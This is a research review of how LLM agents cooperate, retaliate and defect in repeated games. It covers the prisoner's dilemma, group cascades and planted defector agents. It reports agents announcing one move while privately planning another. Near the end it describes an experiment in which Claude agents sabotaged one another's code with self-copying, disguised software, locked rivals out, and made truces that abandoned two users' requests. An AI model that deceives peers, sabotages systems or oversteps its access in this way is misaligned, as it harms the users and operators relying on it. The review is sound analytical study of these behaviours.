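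One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half before all three split it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2, so cooperating means claiming 5. In the trust game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but one of them can get 20 by defecting while the other cooperates.

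The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with two rounds of history and then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
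| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of these 28 combinations as "memory cursed". Cooperation fell by more than ten percentage points in 16 of them. The other two are Mistral in the traveler's dilemma, where it fell by nine points, and Mistral in the trust game, where it fell by three.

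In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less as they saw more past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds when it saw one past round, 92% with two, 36% with five and 12% with 40. Its rate rose to 21% with 80, but that is well within the variation between runs. With no history, the seven models' cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82%, which is expected because agents that remember nothing cannot punish a defection.

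The other five models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma once they saw any history. Their records contained almost no defections, and the researchers never inserted one, so these results don't show that the models can keep cooperating after a long record of defections. In the trust game, where defections did occur, cooperation collapsed in four of those five models as the history grew. The overall rates also don't separate first defections from retaliation.

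Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that both moves then stay in the prompt for many rounds. As defections fill the record, the model becomes more likely to keep defecting. This is more likely to start when the prompt includes more past rounds. If each player's move had a 1% chance of being a stray defection, a two-round history would contain no defections 96% of the time, but an 80-round history only 20% of the time.

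The models' written reasoning gives some support to this account. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 36 to 15 per thousand when the history grew from two rounds to 80, while words such as "betray" and "risk" fell only from 14 to 13. The reasoning seems to have stopped including plans for cooperation without becoming more suspicious. However, an agent already stuck in mutual defection would probably write less about cooperation, so the collapse may have caused the change in wording.

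### Tests that reversed the effect

In the most informative test, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though less so when they left more real rounds in place. A long prompt therefore doesn't cause the collapse by itself. The invented records may have improved the model's assessment of its partner or given it a cooperative pattern to continue, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

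In another test, the researchers trained Mistral further on examples of reasoning about future benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate whatever the other player does, which would also produce rates near 100% when two copies play each other. Pairing it with a constant defector would show whether it can still punish.

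Removing written reasoning increased cooperation in some games. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned in writing and 100% when it gave only its move. Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning lets a model list past defections and justify retaliating. But they highlight each model's largest effect across the games, and elsewhere the effect sometimes reversed. In the public goods game with 80 rounds of history, Gemma cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

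The researchers also paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama 4 Scout agent with the short history cooperated 32% of the time and its partner 4%. Both agents played the same match, so the gap suggests that the longer history made an agent less likely to cooperate. Part of the gap may come from their roles, because player 1 always had the short history and the two players' payoffs differ.

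A longer record of past moves sometimes leads a model to cooperate again. In Fontana and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 returned to cooperating with a constant defector only when its prompt contained the whole history.

### Does erasing the record help?

Another 2026 experiment seems to contradict the result with invented records. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, the researchers either left the history alone, removed the records of the program's defections, or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell in every condition, from 25.6% to 20.1% overall.

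Cooperation also fell in the control group, so the drop isn't evidence that erasing history does harm. Among agents that could see their history, cooperation fell by 10.0 percentage points when the researchers changed nothing and by 4.2 when they removed the defections. The smaller fall may be a small benefit of the removal or just chance. Other agents never saw any history, so all four conditions were the same for them, yet their cooperation fell by between 0.7 and 6.0 points depending on the condition.

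The two studies don't really conflict, because they changed different things:

- **The partner.** Liu and colleagues' agents played copies of themselves, which could return to cooperation. Monoli and colleagues' program never would, so defecting was the right response throughout.
- **The record.** Liu and colleagues put cooperation into the history. Monoli and colleagues only took information away, and the last three or seven rounds of play with a constant defector still contain nothing but its defections.
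- **The agent's own notes.** Some of Monoli and colleagues' agents wrote a reflection each round, and these reflections stayed in the prompt after the history changed.

An agent's written reflections may matter most to anyone trying to reset it. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 points among those that didn't. Monoli and colleagues think an agent that has written that it must protect itself keeps following that advice after the evidence is gone. They propose erasing the agent's own reasoning along with the game history. A test of whether that restores cooperation would also need a partner willing to cooperate.

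### What the agent infers about its partner

If a model keeps punishing because it has misjudged its partner, its opinion of the partner should get worse before it decides to defect. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for this pattern in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds at the usual payoffs. Its opponents were programs that always cooperated, always defected, moved at random, or played tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round and showed the last ten rounds, but did not name the opponent's strategy.

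To measure what the model believed about its opponent, the researchers cut its reasoning off after each sentence and added a multiple-choice question listing the five types of opponent. They took the probabilities the model gave to the five answer letters and scaled them to add up to 100%. They used a second question to measure the probabilities of cooperating and defecting in the same way. This produced two curves over the course of the reasoning, one for the model's belief about its opponent and one for its intended move.

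Against every opponent, changes in the model's belief about the opponent predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse. The model usually settled on a move only in the last few percent of its reasoning. These results fit with belief guiding the choice, but they don't prove it, because the researchers never changed the belief directly to see whether the move followed. Asking the model about its opponent may also lead it to consider types of opponent it otherwise wouldn't have.

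The model did worst against tit-for-tat. Its average belief that it was facing tit-for-tat fell from 56% in rounds 1–10 to 43% in rounds 21–30, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. As mutual defections filled the visible history, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects. It treated retaliation as hostility, as Gemini did in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament.

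Reasoning often made this mistake worse. Against tit-for-tat, the model's probability of cooperating, which was the best move, fell from 71% before it reasoned to 35% afterwards. Against each of the other four opponents, reasoning made the best move more likely. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up with the wrong belief about tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. In one such round, it was almost certain it was facing tit-for-tat until it reconsidered its own defection in round 3. Within eight sentences, it no longer held that belief, and its probability of defecting had begun to rise.

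The researchers also examined the model's inner layers with a method that shows which words their activity makes more likely. In one game against tit-for-tat, this method picked up "exploit" 605 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the word appeared in the written reasoning. Fear of exploitation may therefore influence a model before the model writes about it.

The model's confusion is partly understandable, because if all ten visible rounds are mutual defections, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection fit the record equally well. The model can tell whether its opponent is playing tit-for-tat only by cooperating, since only tit-for-tat would respond by cooperating in the next round.

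Suppose the model tests its opponent by cooperating once, then defects in the next round while it waits to see the reply. If the opponent always defects, the test loses the model 1 point. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the model can then restore cooperation and earn about 3.6 points more on average than by continuing to defect, given a 70% chance of another round. The test is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 22%. If tit-for-tat is one of three equally likely explanations for the opponent's behavior, that chance is 33%, so continuing to defect is a mistake even when the model can't tell which opponent it has.

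### Changing the model from inside

If a belief or attitude inside the model drives retaliation, changing it directly should change the model's moves. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, tried something close to this with small open models. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that respond to particular ideas. He then added or subtracted a feature while the model chose its fourth move, for each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

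In Llama 3 8B, one feature responds to talk of good and bad faith. The model defected about 70% of the time without steering, 47% when Chojnacki added the feature and 75% when he subtracted it. The 28-point reduction in his abstract is the gap between the two steered rates. Compared with no steering, adding the feature lowered defection by about 23 points. In another model, steering a feature that responds to the word "trust" hardly changed the defection rate, which was 47% in one direction and 50% in the other.

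These results are weak evidence about retaliation, because the rates average over all 64 histories, including those in which the other player never defected. The good-faith feature changed the defection rate fairly steadily for each history, which suggests that it makes the model more cooperative in general. To test forgiveness, a researcher would need to compare the feature's effect after the other player defects with its effect after mutual cooperation.

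### How soon retaliation arrives

A punishment that arrives late deters less, because the defector profits in the meantime. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) tested this with pairs of GPT-5-mini agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Each pair played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which both agents could change their move every second. Each change took effect and became visible to the other agent after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The prompt stated the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward, without suggesting that it exploit the delay.

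| Delay | Mutual cooperation | One agent exploiting the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | Low |
| 5–10 seconds | Much lower | Much more common |
| 15–20 seconds | Partly recovered | Less common again |

Mutual defection hardly changed with the delay. The damage therefore came from one agent defecting while the other cooperated, often with the roles reversing later. This pattern is closer to alternating retaliation than to lasting mutual defection.

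With no delay, retaliation follows almost at once and a defector gains very little. A five-second delay gives a defector about five seconds at 5 points instead of 3, a gain of about 10 points. One agent in the five-second condition mistook the delay for patience, even though the prompt had explained the delay: "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience". It then defected again.

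Fast retaliation deters defection, but it also allows more rounds of retaliation once one agent has defected. The agents mostly played something like tit-for-tat, and an agent that defected often returned to cooperation soon after. The other agent's delayed retaliation then hit it while it was cooperating, so it retaliated in turn. In a 60-second game, such a chain has time for about 12 replies at a five-second delay but only three at 20 seconds. According to Nishimoto and colleagues, moderate delays did the most damage because they were long enough to make defecting tempting and short enough for a chain to build up.

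The researchers reproduced the pattern with a simple model. Its agents play tit-for-tat with a probability of 80% or 90%, and otherwise defect with a probability that rises with the delay. This probability reaches 100% at a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, depending on the setting. At longer delays it can't rise further, but the chains keep getting slower, so cooperation recovers.

The recovery may also be partly an effect of short memory. The prompt showed only the changes of the last 15 seconds, so at a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had disappeared from its history by the time the other agent's retaliation took effect. The agents may have fought less because they could no longer connect the two events. Varying the history length and the delay separately would show which explanation is right.

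The experiment was also small, with ten trials for each delay. The prompts gave every agent the same highly agreeable, highly neurotic and unconscientious personality, and the agreeableness probably encouraged the quick returns to cooperation. The high cooperation at zero delay is better supported, because Friedman and colleagues also found in experiments on people that faster reactions led to more cooperation.

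### How far one defection should change an agent's mind

Whether continued punishment is reasonable depends on how likely the other player is to have defected by mistake. Suppose A and B have been cooperating and A suddenly defects. B considers two explanations. A may play tit-for-tat and have slipped, which happens with probability ε in each round. Or A may have switched to defecting for good, which B thought had a 1% chance of happening in this round. Bayes' rule compares how well each explanation predicts the defection:

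chance that A has switched = 0.01(1 − ε) / [0.01(1 − ε) + 0.99ε].

If A defects again in the next round, B multiplies the odds that A has switched by (1 − ε)/ε. This holds even if B retaliates in the same round, because A moves without seeing the retaliation, and a tit-for-tat player would have copied B's earlier cooperation unless it slipped again.

| Error rate B assumes | Chance of a switch after one defection | After two in a row | Should B keep punishing after the second? |
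|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | Over 99.9% | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | Yes |
| 5% | 16% | 78% | No |
| 12.5% | 7% | 33% | No |

The last column assumes that there is a 90% chance of another round, that no later slips occur, and that B has already retaliated once. B can again test A by cooperating once and then defecting while it waits for the reply. Compared with defecting forever, the test gains B about 16 points on average if A plays tit-for-tat and loses B 1 point if A has switched. Punishing without a test is therefore reasonable only when the chance that A has switched is above about 94%, which after two defections means an error rate below about 2.4%.

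B's first response matters much less. If A only slipped, B averages 30 points by letting the defection pass and 29.3 by retaliating once and then cooperating again. If A has switched, the figures are 9 and 10. Defecting forever earns B only 14 points if A slipped, so it is the only one of the three responses that can lose B many points.

A model whose prompt never mentions errors may assume that every defection is deliberate, which would make lasting punishment look sensible. That would fit Akata and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 resumed cooperation only after they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. But the assumption is a poor one when the other player is a language model, because language models choose their words partly at random. Chojnacki ran the model Mixtral with a small amount of randomness against an opponent that never defected, and Mixtral sometimes defected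 in over 60% of rounds and sometimes in almost none.

Once B is punishing in every round, it learns nothing new about A's strategy from further defections. A tit-for-tat player would defect in response to B, and a player that had switched to constant defection would defect anyway, so the odds between the two should not change. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment, however, the model became more confident that its tit-for-tat partner was a constant defector as mutual defections accumulated, and so treated the results of its own punishment as evidence against its partner.

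## How defection starts and spreads in groups

When two agents play each other, retaliation affects only the player that defected. In many group games, each player makes one move per round, which affects everyone. One example is the three-player public goods game in Liu and colleagues' study, where points put into the shared pot grow by half.

| Who keeps their point | A's points | B's points | C's points |
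|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A keeps its point and B retaliates by doing the same in the next round, A and C each lose half a point, even though C has cooperated throughout. B cannot avoid hurting C unless the rules let it penalise A alone. C may then respond to B's retaliation as if it were a new defection. B also gains half a point by retaliating, so the other players can't tell from its moves alone whether it is punishing A or taking advantage of C.

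### Thresholds and cascades

Players in a group may put up with different amounts of defection before they stop cooperating. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of variation using the example of a riot. In his model, a person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Instigators have a threshold of zero, so they riot even if nobody else does.

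Suppose there are ten agents, numbered 0 to 9, and agent n defects for good once n others have defected. Agent 0 defects in round 1, agent 1 in round 2, and so on, until all ten defect in round 10. If agent 1's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but only agent 0 ever defects, because agents 1 and 2 are both waiting for a second defector and the rest need at least three.

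The second group is still fragile. If agent 9 defects once by accident, agents 1 and 2 see two defectors and stop cooperating. That makes four defectors, which is enough for agents 3 and 4 to stop cooperating too. Five rounds after the accident, all ten agents are defecting. Replacing agent 9 with an agent that always defects would have the same effect.

Researchers can look for cascades by planting defectors in a group, but the planted agents lower the cooperation rate through their own moves. If one agent in ten always defects, the group's rate falls from 100% to 90% even if the other agents don't react. Only a larger fall shows that they changed their behaviour.

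### Copies of one model can defect together

Copies of the same model probably have similar thresholds. If ten agents all have a threshold of 3, two defectors won't cause any others to defect, but a third will cause the other seven to defect in the next round. Copies can also all start defecting in the same round if they respond to the same situation in the same way.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic observed that agents who could communicate all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so they act alike when these are similar. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. When agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, they flooded it with requests. In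 one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

When agents behave alike, occasional defections can turn into a collapse of cooperation. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of defecting in any round. If they choose independently, all ten defect together once in ten billion rounds on average. If they always make the same choice, all ten defect together once in ten rounds on average. The average number of defections per round is one in both cases.

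When every agent defects at once, none has exploited another, so alternating retaliation can't follow. Whether they start cooperating again depends on how they respond to mutual defection. Judging by the profiles Pal and colleagues measured with one round of history, copies of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 would return to cooperation immediately, while copies of GPT-4o would keep defecting.

Anthropic reported the prisoner's dilemma result in only one sentence, without giving the number of agents, rounds or runs, the payoffs, or what the agents did afterwards. If the agents knew which round was last, backward induction could explain why they defected together. They might also have agreed on a strategy through their messages, in which case communication would matter as well as similarity. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't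 all be Claude models.

### Broken announcements

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-documented case. Groups of five agents played six different games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan and announced an action to the group. The agents announced in turn, and each chose what to do after hearing all the announcements. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

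One game was the diner's dilemma, in which the group splits a restaurant bill equally. Each agent gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Five copies of GPT-5.2 went against their announcements 96.7% of the time, typically by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. They earned 2 points each per round when they could have earned 3. The copies defected simultaneously from the first round, before there was any defection to punish.

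A broken announcement isn't always a defection, though. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements even more often in this game, 98.4% of the time, but it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Its groups averaged 2.99 points. Each model's rate also depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
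| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |

Shi and colleagues counted a breach as planned if the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement. In the games where agents broke their word most often, over 90% of breaches were planned. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where at least one agent must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches in that game were planned, and its breach rate rose from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth.

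Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to rely on other agents to volunteer. The order of moves makes this easy, since an agent that has offered to pay can withdraw its offer after hearing that another agent will pay. If they are right, these defections were a response to cooperation, so more forgiving agents wouldn't have prevented them.

The procedure may partly explain the share of planned breaches. The prompt for the private plan had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which could suggest to the agent that the two might differ. Each agent then saw its plan again when making its final choice. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

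Agents can become more honest without becoming more cooperative. When one Claude agent played the diner's dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them promised to order the cheap meal in the first round and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully said they would order the expensive meal. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still defected and earned 2 points each.

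Defection by most of a group also does not always spread to the rest. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points, while they averaged 2.62. The Llama agent could have closed the gap by always ordering the expensive meal too, but the gap lasted all ten rounds.

### Groups with agents told to cooperate

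*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting cooperators in a group, rather than defectors. Each group had five copies of one small open model, and every pair played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The agents knew how long each match would last but not who they were playing. They saw the moves of the current match and an anonymous record of earlier matches. In each group, none, two or all five of the agents had a prompt telling them to stay cooperative, treat occasional defections as mistakes and retaliate only briefly.

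Jung and colleagues measured how often each kind of agent cooperated and when it first defected. The table shows how both measures changed in the mixed groups. It compares ordinary agents in those groups with ordinary agents in groups that had no prompted cooperators, and prompted agents with those in groups where all five agents had the prompt. Changes in cooperation are in percentage points, and a negative number of rounds means an earlier first defection.

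| Model | Ordinary agents: cooperation | Ordinary agents: first defection | Prompted agents: cooperation | Prompted agents: first defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +14.2 | +1.3 rounds | −3.5 | −1.0 rounds |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +11.8 | +0.5 | −19.0 | −3.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.9 | 0.0 | −12.1 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.5 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.9 | −2.9 | −23.5 | −6.5 |

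Jung and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the first three models, which reason at length before answering, and the last two, which don't. On average, the ordinary agents cooperated 9 percentage points more in the reasoning group and 10 points less in the non-reasoning group. But Olmo hardly changed, and the earlier first defections in that second group came entirely from Gemma.

How strongly a model reciprocates may explain more than whether it reasons. In separate two-player tests, Qwen's cooperation rate was 93 percentage points lower after a partner defected on it than after mutual cooperation. The drop was 47 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Gemma and 9 for Olmo, while Llama's rate was 28 points higher. Qwen and DeepSeek were also the only two models whose ordinary agents clearly became more cooperative, though five models are too few to establish a pattern.

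The figures for prompted agents are more informative about how defection spreads. In all five models, these agents cooperated less and defected sooner when three of their four partners were ordinary agents. The planted agents' moves can't explain these changes, because Jung and colleagues compare agents of the same kind. However, some of the extra defections may be the brief retaliation that the prompt allowed.

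The prompted agents may also have influenced only their direct partners. In a mixed group, half of an ordinary agent's matches were against prompted cooperators. If it cooperated 18 points more in those matches and no more in the others, its average would still rise by 9 points. To show that cooperation or defection spreads beyond direct partners, researchers would need to look only at matches between ordinary agents.

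### Planted defectors in a network

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, planted five defectors among 104 agents. Each agent played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against each of its neighbours, of which it had about six. It could choose a different move for each neighbour, because the prompt identified the opponent and showed their last three rounds together. The planted agents had instructions to exploit trust and never forgive, and they defected in every round in the five pairs that Chen and colleagues published.

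With the planted agents, the share of cooperative moves fell from 0.954 to 0.830 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.779 to 0.654 for GLM-4.7. These rates include the planted agents' own moves. If the other 99 agents had behaved as before, the rates would have been 99/104 of the original ones, or about 0.908 for GPT-5.5 and 0.742 for GLM-4.7.

| Share of cooperative moves | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without planted defectors | 0.954 | 0.779 |
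| Calculated: only the planted agents defect more | 0.908 | 0.742 |
| Calculated: nobody cooperates in any game with a planted agent | 0.862 | 0.704 |
| Observed with planted defectors | 0.830 | 0.654 |

The planted agents' own moves therefore account for about 37% of the fall for GPT-5.5 and 30% for GLM-4.7. The rest came from ordinary agents, but some of them were retaliating against a planted defector, so not all of it is evidence of a cascade.

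The third row of the table assumes the maximum possible amount of this retaliation. Five planted agents with six neighbours each take part in at most 30 of the 312 games in a round, or 9.6%. Even if nobody cooperated in these games, the overall cooperation rate for each model would be higher than the one observed. The remaining fall, about 0.03 for GPT-5.5 and 0.05 for GLM-4.7, must come from ordinary agents defecting more often against one another. Uneven numbers of neighbours are unlikely to explain it, because the planted agents would need to average about eight neighbours for GPT-5.5 and ten for GLM-4.7.

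A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, seems to show a much larger cascade. Its average payoff fell by more than 30%, to 1.538 points per move. Two players can't average less than 1 point each, so even if every game with a planted agent had ended in mutual defection, the average would have fallen by about 6% at most, had nothing else changed.

The agents' private notes could have helped defection spread. After each round, every ordinary agent wrote up to two sentences about all its games, with instructions to focus on whether cooperation or defection felt safer. It then read this note before playing each of its neighbours. One agent wrote that cooperation felt unsafe after agent 13's betrayal and that it would defect to protect itself. Another planned to defect only against the agent that had exploited it. Notes like the first could lead an agent to defect against all its neighbours after one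 bad experience, and the instruction to write about safety may have encouraged such notes.

The results are averages over three runs, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed. A direct test of the cascade would measure cooperation only among agents with no planted neighbour, probably about three-quarters of the other 99. If those agents also cooperated less, it would mean defection had spread beyond the planted agents' immediate neighbours.

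Chen and colleagues also simulated a financial crisis in which agents rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to withdraw their deposits, sell assets and spread rumours, and how likely they thought a collapse was. Compared with ratings taken before the agents interacted, ratings rose by an average of 2.80 points when one planted agent urged panic and 2.83 points when ten did. It is unclear whether the single planted agent started a cascade, because there was no run in which ordinary agents interacted without a planted agent, and the crisis scenario itself could have caused the rise.

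### When a shared resource collapses

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of up to 12 rounds in which four agents negotiated over a shared resource, such as a fishery, and then each decided how much to take. The researchers made one agent uncooperative by giving it a plan for every round and updating the plan as the conversation went on. The six kinds of plan included open greed, deception, threats and panic buying.

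In the table, overuse is the percentage of individual catches that were too large to be sustainable. The figures with a planted agent are averages over the six kinds of plan.

| Model | Rounds survived, none planted | Rounds survived, one planted | Overuse, none planted | Overuse, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
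| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Only the two GPT models fit the contrast Kulshreshtha and colleagues draw between perfectly stable cooperative groups and groups that collapse within one to seven rounds. The other four models often exhausted the resource even without a planted agent, and Mistral 7B did so just as quickly with or without one.

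One greedy agent can exhaust the resource alone, so a collapse doesn't show that the other three agents started defecting. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 units of fish and the remaining stock doubles after each round. Four agents taking 10 units each can fish there indefinitely. One of the published plans has the greedy agent take 25 units a round. If the other three keep taking 10, the group takes 55 units in the first round and leaves 45, which grow to 90. The second round leaves 35, which grow to 70, and the third leaves 15, which grow to 30. In round 4 the agents try to take 55 again and empty the lake.

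The overuse figures don't show whether defection spread either, because an agent can start to count as overusing the lake without increasing its catch. The planted agent makes one catch in four, so it can account for at most 25% overuse. GPT-5-mini's 17% is below that, and the other five models are above it. But the sustainable catch falls as the stock shrinks. In the example, it falls from 12.5 units per agent in round 1 to 8.75 in round 3, when the three agents still taking 10 units also count as overusing the lake. Half of all catches in the first three rounds would be too large, even though defection hadn't spread. To find out whether it did spread, researchers would need to compare what each of the other agents took with what it took when no agent was planted.

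One of the six plans was for a punisher, which took 6 to 8 units a round and threatened to take 40 in every later round if anyone took more than 8. On average this was the least destructive plan, because the punisher kept to the limit until someone else broke it. But if the punisher carried out its threat starting from a full lake, and the other three agents took 8 units each, the lake would be empty in the third round. That would leave nothing for anyone, including the two agents that had never broken the limit.

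## Retaliation when agents can do more than defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, a feud leaves each player with 1 point per round at worst. Agents working on the same computer system have no such limit. They can choose how severely to retaliate, and one agent can sometimes stop another from acting at all.

When agents choose how hard to strike, small misjudgements compound. Suppose two agents try to return exactly the harm they suffered, but both overestimate it by 20%. Each strike then does 1.2 times as much harm as the last, and the tenth reply does about six times as much as the first strike. Generosity can still end the feud. If each agent returns only 75% of the harm it perceives, each strike does 0.9 times as much harm as the last, so the strikes fade and the total harm comes to ten times that of the first strike.

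The power to disable an opponent weakens deterrence, because a disabled player cannot retaliate. Suppose a player faces grim trigger, and its first defection has a probability p of disabling the other player for good. If the attack works, the attacker collects 5 points in every later round. If it fails, both players defect for ever and collect 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4p)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ(1 − p) ≥ 1/2.

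When p = 0, the threshold is grim trigger's usual δ = 1/2. At p = 0.25 it rises to 2/3, and once p reaches 1/2, no threat of later punishment can deter an attack, however long the game is likely to last. Both players face this temptation, so each also has a reason to attack before the other does.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic gave agents this kind of power in its experiment with conflicting instructions, published in August 2026. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine held a Python program. One agent had to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

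With every model, the agents assumed that their rivals were deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own work and attacked their rivals' with increasingly aggressive software, some of which copied itself or posed as a harmless system tool. Self-defence probably drove part of this escalation. An agent can restore a program that a rival has removed, but if the rival has automated the removal, the agent needs a stronger measure just to get back to where it was.

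Some agents considered the harm they might do. One Mythos Preview agent described cutting off the others' access as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. The last column of the table shows whose version of the program would probably remain.

| Ending | What happened | Whose version remains |
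|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | The agent that locked them out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue | The remaining agent |
| Truce | All three agreed on a way to stop | Depends on the agreement |
| Not settled | The conflict continued until time ran out | Whichever agent acted last |

About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Anthropic attributes this to the older models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

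The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. These runs count as truces even though that agent had already won by force and could negotiate from a much stronger position than its rivals. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and may simply use force sooner.

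Many truces began when the agents found that their instructions conflicted. They apologised in messages attached to their code, removed the harmful software and asked for a human to step in.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest instead. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the best version. In one of these runs, the Rust agent proposed the contest expecting to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen choosing measures that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up control of the program.

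*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, points out that by making this agreement, the agents abandoned what two of the three users had asked for. Those two users would have ended up with the same program if the Rust agent had locked the other agents out. A truce between agents is therefore a poor measure of success unless their users have a say in it.

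### How far this resembles mutual defection

Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's three agents could not all succeed by cooperating. Only one version could replace the program, so two agents would have failed even without sabotage. The agents also had no earlier period of cooperation to return to.

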